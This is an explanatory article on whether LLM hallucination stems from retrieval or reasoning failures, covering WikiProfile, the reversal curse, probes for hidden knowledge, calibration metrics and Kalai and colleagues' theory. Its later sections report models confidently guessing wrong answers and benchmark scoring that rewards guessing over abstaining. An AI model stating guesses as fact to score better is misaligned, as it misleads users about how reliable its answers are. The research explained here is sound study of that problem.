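# Is hallucination in large language models a retrieval failure or a reasoning failure, and why the answer decides the fix

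## What it means to call a false answer a retrieval failure or a reasoning failure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

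The model may have given wrong dates because its training text never contained this birthday, or because the text did contain it and the model could not produce it when asked. The missing date may also be a lesser problem than the model's answering at all when the prompt gave it the option not to. People who stress the missing or unreachable fact call this a retrieval failure. Those who stress the unwarranted reply often call it a reasoning failure, a label that also covers mistakes in logic. The diagnosis matters because a model without the date needs somewhere to look it up, while a model that answers regardless needs training to hold back.

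### How a model comes by its answers

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word. Developers set these numbers in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's post accompanying the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. Arbitrary facts follow no pattern, and the post compares them to a pet's birthday, which even an advanced program would keep getting wrong if it had to guess from a photograph.

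In post-training, developers use further examples and feedback to teach the pretrained model to answer questions, follow instructions and, ideally, abstain (decline to answer) when it has no reliable answer.

Parametric knowledge is what a trained model can draw from its weights alone. Developers commonly supplement it in two ways when the model answers a question. They can let the model generate text for itself before its final answer, which is called thinking, reasoning or chain of thought. They can also give it documents or search results to answer from, which is called retrieval augmentation, or RAG.

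### Where an answer can fail

To answer correctly, a model must hold the needed fact in its weights, retrieve it in response to the question, and combine it properly with other facts. Some signal must then indicate whether the result is reliable, and the model must state or withhold the result accordingly. These steps are a way to sort errors and do not describe separate parts inside the model.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from producing it. Its example is the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may have an encoding failure ("empty shelves"), meaning it never stored the fact, because the training text contained little about it or the model was too small. Or it may have a recall failure ("lost keys"), meaning it stored the fact but can't produce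 it in answer to this question. Such a model might correctly name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

Since nobody outside the leading companies can inspect the weights of their models, Calderon and colleagues define both terms by behaviour. To test encoding, they show the model a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a direct question placed at the end of the passage. To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions, two in each direction and each in a different wording. For every question *q* they compute a grade

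*g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)*

A fact counts as encoded if *g(q)* exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It counts as known only if *g(q)* exceeds 0.5 on all four questions. The standard for knowledge is higher because one success in a helpful setting is enough to show that a fact is encoded, but dependable recall should hold up when the question's wording or direction changes.

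The framework also has a category for facts that a model stores but produces only after thinking. When thinking turns a wrong answer into a right one, the extra text may only have helped the model recall a stored fact, so the correction doesn't prove that the original error was a reasoning failure. In a rarer category, the model answers correctly after thinking even though it failed the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues suggest that it may have worked the answer out from other facts or made an educated guess, and they regard such answers as less reliable.

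Other questions require a calculation or combining several facts. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that answers 50 when asked for 5+5×5. The correct answer is 30, and the mistake is adding before multiplying. Looking up more facts would not obviously help. Kalai and colleagues report a similar case in which DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates reasoning before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and arrived at 1.

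Once a model has a candidate answer, it may or may not have a usable signal of how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers use the term "knowledge boundary" for the line between what a model can answer reliably and what it cannot. A boundary failure is a confident answer to a question beyond that line. It can happen because the signal is poor, or because the model doesn't use a good signal, which training can encourage. Under ordinary test scoring, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. The theory that Kalai and colleagues develop starts from this difference.

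In the birthday example, the model went wrong in at least two ways. It didn't produce the correct date, and it gave a date anyway. Three different dates in three attempts look more like guessing than a firmly stored mistake, though they don't show whether the correct date was somewhere in the weights. Giving the model a source for the date or getting it to decline to answer would have removed the falsehood, but only the source would have produced the correct answer. A single error may therefore be both a retrieval failure and a reasoning failure, so it is more useful to ask which repair would help with which errors, and with what drawbacks.

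### Two meanings of "retrieval" and two of "reasoning"

Retrieval can mean recalling a fact from the model's own weights or fetching documents from outside. The argument that models store many facts they cannot recall uses the first sense, and the argument over whether web search ends hallucination uses the second. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the model fails to get a fact it needs, but the remedies differ. Calderon and colleagues propose to treat recall failures with post-training and thinking, which make better use of what the weights already hold. Search gets the fact from an outside source, but it may return the wrong page, or the model may misreport the right one.

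Encoding failures, in which the model never stored the fact, are not strictly retrieval failures. Those who argue that hallucination is a retrieval failure include them anyway, because in practice the model lacks what it needs to answer whether the fact is missing or stored but unreachable.

"Reasoning failure" is ambiguous too. It can mean a bad inference, as in the sum that came out at 50, or a model's bad judgement about whether it knows enough to answer. The birthday question required no inference, so anyone who calls that error a reasoning failure must mean bad judgement. The argument that models answer when they do not know is about judgement, and so are the disputes over whether models can detect their own ignorance and whether training can teach them to abstain. The argument about longer thinking starts with inference but also involves judgement, because thinking for longer may change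 how willing a model is to say that it has no answer.

### Measuring accuracy and doubt

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It treats wrong answers and abstentions alike, so it can hide large differences in how often models answer wrongly. OpenAI's post gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, with 24% correct against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and abstained on 1%, while the newer model got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

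Accuracy on attempted questions, which excludes abstentions, is about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 of every 48 attempts) and about 24% for o4-mini (24 of every 99). This figure also misleads on its own, because a model could score 100% by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, therefore ask evaluators to track both figures.

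A model can abstain sensibly only if there is a way to distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones. Researchers do this with confidence scores, which they derive from sources such as the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the variation in its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, or the model's assessment of its own answer.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give a simple example of a model with calibration but no discrimination. The model reports 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A rule that withholds answers below some level of confidence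 would withhold all of them or none.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, it might assign 90% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. This is bad calibration because the answers rated at 80% are never correct, but a cut-off at 85% would remove every error and keep every right answer.

Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, explain it as the probability that an error receives higher uncertainty than a non-error. The two answers are picked at random, and a tie counts as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always reports 60% scores 0.5 because every comparison is a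 tie, while the model with the 90% and 80% scores reaches 1.0. Whether models can recognise their own errors is a question about discrimination, which evidence of good calibration does not establish.

### How definitions tilt the dispute

Researchers disagree about which errors are hallucinations, and the definition they choose can partly decide the question before any experiment is run. Kalai and colleagues count plausible falsehoods as hallucinations. They call these falsehoods overconfident, but their formal analysis does not grade errors by how hedged the answer is. Under this definition, a hallucination can have any cause, from a missing fact to a counting mistake.

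Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. They treat a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis. They also exclude reasoning errors from their scope. Every hallucination in their sense therefore involves a failure to convey doubt, whatever else went wrong, so honest hedging becomes a remedy almost by definition.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long conversations, defines hallucinations as ungrounded claims, which neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its context support. It excludes reasoning errors, stale training data and retrieval errors, such as a search system returning irrelevant documents. By this definition, a hallucination cannot be a reasoning failure in the sense of bad inference. It can still be a failure to retrieve stored knowledge, because the exclusion of retrieval errors covers only outside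 documents. For example, a model that has stored the right date but states a wrong one has made a claim that its knowledge does not support.

Their definition follows *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which separates hallucination from factual error. *HalluLens* gives the example of a hypothetical model, trained on data up to September 2023, that says Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but *HalluLens* does not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data.

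Applied to the same four answers, the definitions give different counts:

| Answer | Plausible falsehood | Confident error | Ungrounded claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong birthday, stated flatly | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The same wrong birthday, offered as a guess | Counts | Does not count | Counts if nothing supports it |
| Tokyo as the latest Olympics, after Paris | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
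| 5+5×5 = 50 | Counts | Outside the scope | Does not count |

A claim that some method halves hallucinations means little unless we know which errors were counted. When asking what causes hallucinations, it is safest to define them broadly, as plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact, because this definition leaves every explanation open.

Almost every survey includes two older divisions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Research on summaries then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute and may be true. Liu and colleagues use a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street to show that whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends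 on the source it is checked against. If a model reads the passage and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a researcher on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct. Bang and colleagues have since redefined "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data.

The other division separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. Alansari and Luqman class the faulty sum as a faithfulness error, along with ignoring a request to translate.

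Both divisions classify outputs by comparing them with a reference, not by what caused them. If a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, the answer is a factuality error whether the model never stored Riyadh, could not recall it, or guessed. The label therefore doesn't help a developer choose between giving the model search, having it think before answering, and training it to abstain.

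Some recent work divides errors by cause instead. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate cases where the model lacks the answer from cases where it has the answer but still gets it wrong. They recommend outside sources or abstention for the first, and better prompts or intervention in the model's computation for the second. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, make a similar distinction by checking whether rewording the question or changing the instructions or sampling settings ever produces the right answer. This check is not yet common. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether such changes would remove the error.

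## The case for retrieval failure: facts the model lacks or cannot reach

People who call hallucination a retrieval failure argue that a model states a falsehood because it could not produce the correct fact. Until recently, they assumed the fact was missing from the model's weights. The newer argument is that leading models have stored most of the well-documented facts they get wrong, but fail to produce them when asked.

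### Rare facts and missing knowledge

The argument started with rare facts, which researchers call "long-tail" facts because a few facts appear very often in training text and a great many hardly appear at all. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how many of a model's training documents were relevant to each question in two standard sets of factual questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

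The researchers tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, and both models did badly on those that had few.

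Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *When Not to Trust Language Models* with a simpler measure of rarity, the number of views a subject's Wikipedia page receives. They wrote 14,000 questions on subjects of varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 got 19%. Increasing model size improved accuracy mostly on popular subjects.

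Both teams concluded that the models had failed to memorise the rare facts, and neither thought bigger models would be enough. Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped with rare facts, but they estimated that good accuracy would take 10^15 parameters by one figure in their paper and 10^18 by another, which is thousands or millions of times the size of BLOOM-176B. Both teams thought it more promising to give the model outside documents.

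This view is still current. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge as persisting despite scale. Other researchers assume that the more popular a subject is, the more a model has stored about it. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at spotting false statements about popular subjects (a rank correlation of 0.57), and took this to mean that detection depends on the amount of knowledge in the model. But accuracy would be low whether rare facts are hard to store or are stored but hard to retrieve, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

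### Stored facts that do not come out

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate the two. They used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to pick out facts that link two named things from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They dropped facts that a reader could guess from the preceding text, such as "South Africa" after a mention of Johannesburg, and facts for which a web search found more than one acceptable answer. This left 2,150 facts. Each has ten questions: the two encoding tasks, the four recall questions, and a multiple-choice version of each recall question.

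A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding task in more than half of its gradable attempts, and as known only if the model meets the same threshold on each of the four recall questions. The researchers put every question to 13 models eight times, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million responses. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

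The results without thinking for eight of the models are below. The last column divides the second by the first.

| Model | Facts encoded (%) | Facts encoded and recalled (%) | Share of encoded facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 61 |
| Gemma3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 47 |
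| Gemma3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 37 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 24 |
| Gemma3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 6 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of them and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking recovers some of these. Perfect storage would raise the share of facts Gemini-3-Pro encodes by only 2 percentage points, so most of the room for improvement on this benchmark is in recall.

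In Gemma3, a family of open Google models that differ mainly in size, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Facts that the model stored but did not recall without thinking rose from 13% to 40% of the total. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can reach. But the last column of the table suggests that access improved as well, since the smallest model recalled 6% of the facts it had stored and the largest recalled 47%. Stored but unrecalled facts became more common because the larger models had stored so many more facts.

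A fact's popularity made more difference to recall than to storage in most of the models Calderon and colleagues tested. They compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. But it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was substantially larger than the storage gap in ten of the 13 models, all but the three smallest Gemma3 models. This fits the older results if the models of 2022 resembled the small Gemma3 models and often lacked rare facts, while current models store them but often fail to recall them.

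Differences in wording did not explain the recall failures, and the direction of the question mattered more. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that kept the source's phrasing with questions in everyday language and found no significant difference in any of their 104 statistical tests.

### The reversal curse

A reverse question gives the second of two things mentioned in the source text and asks for the first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, which follow the order of the source. GPT-5, for example, recalled 83% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones.

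*The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), gave this weakness its name. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

The researchers could not see GPT-4's training text, so they also ran a controlled experiment. They gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, always stated with the name first, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The model then gave the right description for a name 50% of the time, but it never gave the right name for a description, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Yet GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt.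 The curse therefore comes from how training puts facts into the weights, not from a general inability to infer that if A is B, then B is A.

Calderon and colleagues argue from multiple-choice results that the reversal curse is a recall failure. If models had never learned the backward link, they should do badly on reverse questions in any format. But when the right answer was among four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and fail only when they must produce the answer themselves.

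But a model can also pass such a test by taking each option in turn and recalling facts about it in the forward direction. If the options for the Boardwalk question include Oasis, for example, the model can recall where Oasis first played. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found signs that models do something like this. They trained six chat models on text about invented celebrities. When the text put the name first, the models could almost never produce the name from the description, but they picked it out of four options 65% to 78% of the time. When the text put the description first, the models produced the name unaided at least 84% of the time, but their choices among four options were close to random.

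The reason seems to be that models start from names. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, they usually began with one of the names in the answer choices. That helps only if training taught the model to go from name to description. Much like Calderon and colleagues, Lin and colleagues see the curse as poor backward recall, but their experiment shows that success at multiple choice doesn't prove that a model stored a backward link.

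Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) give more reason for doubt in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained small models to fill in hidden words, a method that reduces the reversal curse. On three sets of artificial facts, reverse accuracy rose from near zero to between 17% and 100%, depending on the facts and the type of model. The improvement disappeared if training never required the model to predict the first-named item. Even with the improvement, the models' internal activity for a fact remained far from their activity for its reverse, as though they had stored the two as separate entries.

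If large models also store the two directions of a fact separately, some reverse failures are encoding failures, because the model never stored the backward direction. WikiProfile's encoding test would not detect these failures, since its passages always lead up to the second-named item. Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models of at most 4 billion parameters and looked only for simple, linear relationships, so whether GPT-5 also stores the two directions separately is an open question.

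### Right answers that a model ranks first and never gives

Calderon and colleagues infer from a model's answers what it has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked at the model's internal computation instead. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and if the reference answer did not come up they added it to the list. They then measured knowledge by how well a score ranks the candidates:

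*K = pairs in which the correct answer outscores the incorrect one / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer*

The score can be external, for example the probability that the model will produce the answer or will call it true when asked. It can also be internal. For the internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. They trained it on separate questions so that it could not learn the test answers. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external score does.

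One of their questions asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2, the model they asked, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranked by these probabilities, the correct answer was higher in three of the eight pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

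Averaged over the three models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so hidden knowledge varies widely between models. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases will be luck, because the probe has to rank some answer first, and a lucky ranking is more likely when the samples contain few different wrong answers.

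The probe also has an easier task than the model, because it judges an answer it is given, which is closer to recognising a fact than to recalling it. Still, the experiment supports the retrieval account in a way WikiProfile can't, because it finds information favouring the right answer inside the model when the model is likely to answer wrongly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may draw out such hidden facts, and that the two studies describe the same problem from different sides.

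### How much the measurements can bear

WikiProfile counts a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. These criteria favour finding recall failures. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered all four questions correctly for 65% of its stored facts, so the other 35% counted as recall failures. It answered both direct questions correctly for 83%, so using only those questions would have reduced recall failures to 17%.

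About half of GPT-5's apparent recall failures count as failures only because the model must also answer in reverse, and in those cases the backward link may never have existed. The other failures still cover about 16% of all the facts in the benchmark, more than three times the share that GPT-5 had failed to store. These figures still support the conclusion that recall is the larger problem, though it is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The conclusion also holds under a stricter threshold, since the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues required success in more than 99% of gradable attempts instead of more than half.

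The encoding test may also count guesses as stored facts. The source passages have a median length of 100 words and contain many clues. One describes the Scottish band Love and Money, gives the city and year in which it formed, names three founders who had played together before, and stops at "along with bassist". A model might continue with "Bobby Paterson" because it stored this fact or because it associates the name with those musicians. In the second case, a later failure to answer the short question would look like a failure of recall, even though the model had only guessed the name.

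Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma3 model could supply only 14% of the answers from the same passages, so the clues in them do not make the answers obvious. A stronger model could still infer more from those clues. Testing models on passages about events after their training ended could show whether this happens, because every correct answer would have to be a guess or an inference.

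Another limit is that all the facts come from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and other websites repeat much of what it contains. The filtering also favoured facts that a web search could verify. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile are therefore well documented compared with most human knowledge, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other sources. A private individual's birthday or a detail of a company's internal policy may appear once in the training text or not at all. For facts like these, the older explanation, that the model lacks the knowledge, is probably still right.

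### What each diagnosis implies

If the model never stored a fact, the developer can train a larger model or add text containing the fact to the training data. Both are expensive for long-tail facts, as the estimates by Kandpal and colleagues show, and neither helps with events that happen after training. The developer can instead give the model a document or search result when a user asks the question.

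If the model has stored a fact but can't recall it, the developer has to change how the model learns facts or how it uses them. Besides post-training and thinking, Calderon and colleagues suggest having the model write question-and-answer pairs and adding them to the pretraining text, so that the same fact appears in more than one form.

Several teams have proposed training methods to overcome the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train the model on each text twice, once forwards and once in reverse, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The resulting models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing power. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing only the training data can overcome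 the curse, even in a very small model with a single layer. If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right, methods like reverse training may work by giving the model a second entry for each fact. They would then be supplying missing knowledge, even though the failure looks like poor recall.

A different repair for hidden knowledge is to sample many answers and let a probe choose among them. When Gekhman and colleagues did this with their 1,000 samples per question, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when they made sure the correct answer was always among the candidates. That isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but the difference shows that the method loses accuracy when the correct answer is never sampled.

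Whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it matters more to developers than to users. A user who can give the model a reliable document gets the fact either way. A developer who mistakes recall failures for missing knowledge may spend heavily on extra training text for facts the model already holds.

### Why the model gives a wrong answer at all

Neither a missing fact nor an unreachable one explains why a model names a different band instead of saying it doesn't know. The WikiProfile experiments could not have shown why. Their instructions told the models to respond only with the answer. The scores left out "I don't know" replies, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would receive a perfect score for that question. A wrong answer offered as a guess counted the same as one stated as fact.

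These choices make sense for testing whether a fact is in the weights, since a model that declines to answer reveals little about what it has stored. But they rule out declining, which is the behaviour that matters most for hallucination. The results don't show how many wrong answers the models would have withheld if allowed to, or whether facts a model has stored but can't recall are more likely to produce confident errors than facts it never had.

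Supporters of the retrieval account can reply that better recall leaves fewer occasions for error. If Gemini-3-Pro could recall everything it has stored, it would answer almost every WikiProfile question correctly, and its tendency to answer without knowing would rarely matter there. That tendency would matter a good deal outside the benchmark, because people also ask about private matters, obscure details and recent events that the model has not stored. When it has no document to consult on such a question, it can avoid a falsehood only by declining to answer or by saying it is unsure.

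## The case for boundary failure: models answer when they do not know

No model can know everything, so some researchers treat ignorance as normal and fault models for answering anyway. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know or asked for more context, as a reliable human assistant would.

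*Nature* published the revised version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in April 2026. The paper's theory explains why pretraining produces falsehoods even when the training text contains none, and why later training has not removed them.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that generating is at least as hard, because any language model can also be used to judge text, by accepting what it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. A model that generated only valid text would also have to be good at judging, so models must make errors in generation where judging is hard.

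For the proof, they take a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. They then imagine a test for the judge. Half of its items come from the same error-free source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. If there are *E* possible errors, the judge accepts a text when the model's probability of generating it is above 1/*E*. The theorem is:

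*error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts / number of errors) − δ*

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can go wrong. It may accept an error. The model generates that error with a probability above 1/*E*, but the error makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's misclassification rate. The judge may also reject valid texts because the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training source. Nearly all the low-probability texts it generates must be errors, because each valid one has a probability of at most 1/*E*.

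The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training source. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better by scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down. This kind of calibration applies to the text a model generates and is different from calibration of the confidence it states. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, since most of the training text gives answers.

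For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. That includes the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

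Judging can be hard for reasons other than missing facts. The form of the model may not suit the task, as when a model that reads "DEEPSEEK" in chunks such as "D/EEP/SEE/K" has to count its letters. The older trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer came more than two words earlier. If the two cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also list false statements in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time.

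### A minimum error rate for arbitrary facts

Birthdays and other facts that follow no pattern have a more specific bound. Its main ingredient is the singleton rate, *s*, which is the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data. With *N* training examples, and at least *E* wrong answers to every question, the theorem gives, with at least 99% probability:

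*error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, each birthday question has 364 wrong answers, and there are 100 million training examples. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can come close to this minimum. With the same numbers, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. The lower bound is useful only for large datasets. With a million examples it falls below 8%, and with 10,000 it is negative.

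The number of facts a model has seen only once can be used to estimate how many it has not seen at all. This is why those facts help predict how often it errs, even though it could have memorised them. Alan Turing worked out that if a fifth of the items in a sample occur only once, then about a fifth of further draws from the same source will be items that were not in the sample. A calibrated model has no basis for correctly answering questions about the unseen facts, but it answers them about as often as the training source does.

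Kalai and Vempala had earlier proved a similar connection in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but their theorem did not cover questions or "I don't know" replies. Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination.

The bound matches some familiar behaviour. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because training text mentions each capital many times. But models also often invent references to books and articles, even though most real references appear many times in other papers and on websites. The bound sets only a minimum, so it allows these errors but doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such titles less reliably than a database would. The recall failures that WikiProfile found are another possible explanation.

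This half of the theory is about missing knowledge, and someone who considers hallucination a retrieval failure could accept all of it. It applies only to models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess, and the model would then no longer be calibrated in the sense of δ. The rest of the theory is about why post-training has only partly done this.

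### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know". Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, because it always scores zero and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

A test can change this by deducting points for errors. If an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining scores zero, a guess is worth making only when its chance of being right is above *t*. Take a question on which the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess is worth 0.3 points on average. With *t* at 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and the model should abstain. (The first version of the preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) The table compares that guess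 with a more confident one:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues argue that the test should also state the penalty in each question, which they call an "open rubric" in the *Nature* version of their paper. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better. Stating it allows a single model to do best under every penalty by adjusting how readily it guesses.

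Two of their experiments use SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. In the ordinary version, the older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, as in OpenAI's earlier figures. It got 20.6% of the questions right, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and declined to answer 63.2%. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. This shows that o4-mini had led in the ordinary version because it guessed more often rather than because it knew more.

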